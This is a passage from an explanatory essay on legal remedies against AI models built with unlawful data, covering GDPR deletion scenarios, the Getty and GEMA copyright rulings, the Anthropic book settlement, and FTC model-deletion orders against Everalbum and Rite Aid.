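| 1. Personal data remain in the model, and the firm runs it | Whether it has a legal basis for using the model, taking the earlier breach into account | Not involved | Possibly, depending on the case |
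| 2. Personal data remain in the model, and the chain runs it | Whether its own training was lawful, and whether it must tell the chain about any erasure | Where the data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement | Possibly, depending partly on how well the chain checked |
| 3. The firm makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | Whether it can prove that the model is anonymous | Whether it has a legal basis for handling new applicants' data | No, if the anonymity is real |

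In the first scenario, the breach matters most clearly if the firm relies on a legitimate interest. The firm has to weigh that interest against the rights of the people in the records, who had no reason to expect this use of their data.

In the second case, the chain is responsible for its own use of the model, even though another company trained it. How thoroughly it must check depends on the risk to the people in the training data. It could hardly overlook a public ruling against the software firm, but it might well miss a theft that only the seller knew about. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare that it complies with data protection law. An authority may take this declaration into account, but the chain can't treat it as proof of compliance.

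The third scenario follows the argument from content. Once the model holds no personal data, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, but it still applies to each new application that the chain feeds in. The authority must itself verify that the model is anonymous, and the EDPB (2025) said in webinar slides that "the bar is high" for meeting this standard.

An authority can still act against the original training in all three scenarios. It can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. This is hard to reconcile with the third scenario, because an order to erase an anonymous model would affect its later use. The EDPB probably means that such an order would rarely be proportionate, but it doesn't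 say so.

Whether an order to delete a model is proportionate depends partly on whether the developer could retrain it. Fine-tuning the hiring tool took about a thirty-thousandth of the computation used for the original model, by the estimate in the previous section. The software firm could delete its fine-tuned weights and retrain with little computation, if it could find lawful records. An order to delete the original model might destroy months of its developer's work. Authorities also consider how serious the breach was, how much personal data it involved and what risks people face.

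### Getty's photographs and Stable Diffusion

Copyright raises a similar question, because developers copy works to train on them. Courts in London and Munich gave seemingly opposite answers in November 2025.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability didn't deny copying Getty's photographs during training. But UK copyright law covers only what happens in the UK, and according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training had taken place on servers abroad. Getty dropped its claim about the training at the end of the trial. It also dropped a claim about the pictures Stable Diffusion generates, saying that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question.

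That left a claim about the model itself. UK law prohibits importing an "infringing copy", at least for someone who has reason to know what it is. An article made abroad can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were such an article because of how they were made. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty didn't claim that Stable Diffusion stores any of its photographs.

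The judge rejected this argument. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), she accepted that the photographs had altered the weights during training, but found that the finished model didn't store them and that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy". Adde (2026) writes in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights had never contained any infringing copies.

A rough calculation shows why the premise is plausible for most photographs. If an image generator's file is 4 gigabytes and it learned from 2 billion images, the file has only two bytes per image, while even a small photograph takes up tens of thousands. But the model could still contain a copy of a particular picture, because it may memorise an image that appears hundreds of times in its training data.

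The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because she thought the appeal had a real prospect of success and no court had yet considered how the phrase "infringing copy" applies to an AI model, according to the National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

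### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific training data and their weights reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset.

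The Munich court found that the models contained the lyrics. According to the law firm CMS, the judges thought it was enough that the models could produce the lyrics in recognisable form, even though the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across many weights.

Suppose a song has 200 words, and that after its title a language model gives each correct next word a probability of 99%. If the software picks words at random according to those probabilities, the chance of getting the whole song right is

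0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. If it always picks the most probable word, it will produce the song every time. A model that had learned only how songs in general tend to go might give each correct word a probability of 20%, and the chance would then be about 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. So OpenAI can be right that the model contains only learned patterns, and the court can be right that it contains the song, because some patterns are so specific that they determine a whole text.

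German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court accepted this exception for the copying done to create the training data, but not for the training itself. On this reading, OpenAI could compile the dataset lawfully and still produce an infringing model.

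The court awarded GEMA damages and information but dismissed a claim that OpenAI had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. It also ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Other German courts don't have to follow this first-instance ruling.

### How far the two rulings conflict

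The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because they rest on different facts. Getty didn't try to prove that its photographs were in the weights, whereas HÄRTING's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* reports that the Munich court was satisfied that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models. An English court with evidence like GEMA's might decide that a model does store a copy. The English judge described weights as the product of learned patterns, but that is also true of a model that can reproduce a song's lyrics, so it wouldn't be enough to reject such a claim.

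If Getty wins its appeal on the argument from origin, a model could be an infringing copy even if it can't reproduce any photographs, and companies that import it could be liable along with its developer. That would go further than the Munich court's reasoning, under which a company that runs a model faces less legal risk if the model can't reproduce protected works.

Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court thinks Google could be liable when answers from Gemini, its AI assistant, infringe copyright. The court doesn't have to follow its advisers. Liability for answers doesn't depend on whether the model's weights contain a copy of the work, because a product can repeat a news article it has just retrieved from the web.

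### The Anthropic settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action in California, authors accused Anthropic of training Claude on pirated books. Judge William Alsup considered the training separately from how Anthropic had acquired the books. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that he held the company could train on books it had bought but had no right to keep pirated copies in a permanent general-purpose library.

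Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025) reports that this comes to about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books downloaded from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal sets no precedent for other companies.

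Anthropic must destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* mentions an exception for scanned copies. The duty to destroy doesn't cover trained models. Authors Guild's *Court grants final approval Anthropic copyright settlement* reports that Anthropic said neither pirate collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially.

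If that is true, Claude's released models didn't learn from these files, and there was little reason to destroy the models. But the statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic never released, and outsiders would find it hard to check. A model that can recite a page from a novel might have learned it from a pirated file, a bought copy or a quotation on a website, since the words are the same in all three. The weights can help show that a model learned a text, but an investigator needs the company's records to find out which copy it learned from.

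### Orders to delete the model too

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further by requiring a company to delete models as well as data. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, which it said had used pictures from its photo app, Ever, for face recognition without users' proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the data and, according to Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data*, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought this was the first FTC settlement of its kind.

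Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, gave a reason based on how the model was made. He said Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. According to the JOLT Digest, he contrasted this with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms they had built.

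The words "in part" make this remedy simple to apply and potentially very harsh. Read literally, the order would cover a model trained on a million properly licensed photographs and a single photograph from an Ever user. Removing that photograph and retraining would probably leave the model almost unchanged, as the formula for influence suggests. But the FTC doesn't have to estimate influence, because the order depends only on whether Everalbum used the data.

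In December 2023 the FTC announced a similar remedy against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC's *Stipulated Order* (2023) records charges of unfair practices in face recognition and data security. According to the FTC, the settlement requires Rite Aid to delete the images it collected and any algorithms developed with them, and to direct third parties to do the same. It also bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The HIPAA Journal reports deadlines of 45 days for deleting the images and 60 days for identifying and instructing everyone who had received them.

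### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What has to go | What can stay in use | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under the GDPR | Some or all of the data, or the model if that is proportionate | An anonymous model, in most cases, or a retrained one | The authority reviews the company's documents and tests |
| GEMA | The lyrics, on infrastructure in Germany | Models that don't contain the lyrics | Ask the model for the lyrics |
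| *Bartz* | Pirated files and copies of them, with exceptions | All trained models | Inspect Anthropic's storage and records |
| Everalbum | The data and every model developed with them | Models developed without them | Reporting and compliance duties for 20 years |
| Rite Aid | The images and any algorithms developed with them, including those held by others | Algorithms developed without them, though not for surveillance by Rite Aid for five years | Yearly certification by the chief executive |

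GEMA's order may be hard to check, although it looks the easiest because anyone can ask ChatGPT for the lyrics. If OpenAI added a filter that blocked them, the test would give the same result whether or not the weights still held the songs. Tests of machine unlearning have the same problem. OpenAI might also satisfy the order's storage requirement by keeping its models on servers outside Germany, without changing the weights.

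Deleting a model leaves less doubt than trying to remove something from it, provided the company deletes every copy. Testing can't prove that every copy is gone, because an employee may have one on a private drive. A regulator could search the company's computers for the model's hash, but changing a single weight slightly would change the hash. These remedies therefore depend on records, sworn statements and penalties for lying. Rite Aid must also have outsiders assess its security programme, but a finding of good security wouldn't establish that an old algorithm had been deleted.

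Any remedy based on origin needs good records from the start. Mondaq notes that Getty had trouble proving where Stable Diffusion was trained, partly because Stability had kept limited records.

### Unlawful data and bad data

None of these remedies is designed to improve a model's performance. Pirated novels are as well written as purchased ones, and photographs taken from users without consent can be excellent for training face recognition models. Deleting such data may even make the next model worse.

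Lawful data can also cause failures. The kitchenware shop had the right to train on its own returns policy, but the policy was outdated.

The FTC complained of both kinds of problem in Rite Aid's case. The company hadn't told customers about the face recognition, and many of its tens of thousands of images were of poor quality, taken from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The FTC says the system produced thousands of false matches, sometimes with people who had been enrolled thousands of miles away, and that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. Employees followed customers, searched them or called the police as a result. Sharper photographs would probably have reduced the false matches, but customers still wouldn't have known that the stores were scanning their faces.

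The FTC describes the images as a database of suspects that the software compared customers against. If the software never trained on them, the blurry pictures were a system-level fault, like the wrong page in the shop's retrieval component. The order to delete algorithms "developed using" the images might then not apply to a supplier's underlying face-matching model.

Replacing unlawful data with lawful data can also leave a failure unchanged. If the software firm replaces its stolen hiring records with records it has the right to use, but the recruiters who made those hiring decisions also turned away older applicants, the new tool may well score the 56-year-old receptionist 41 again.
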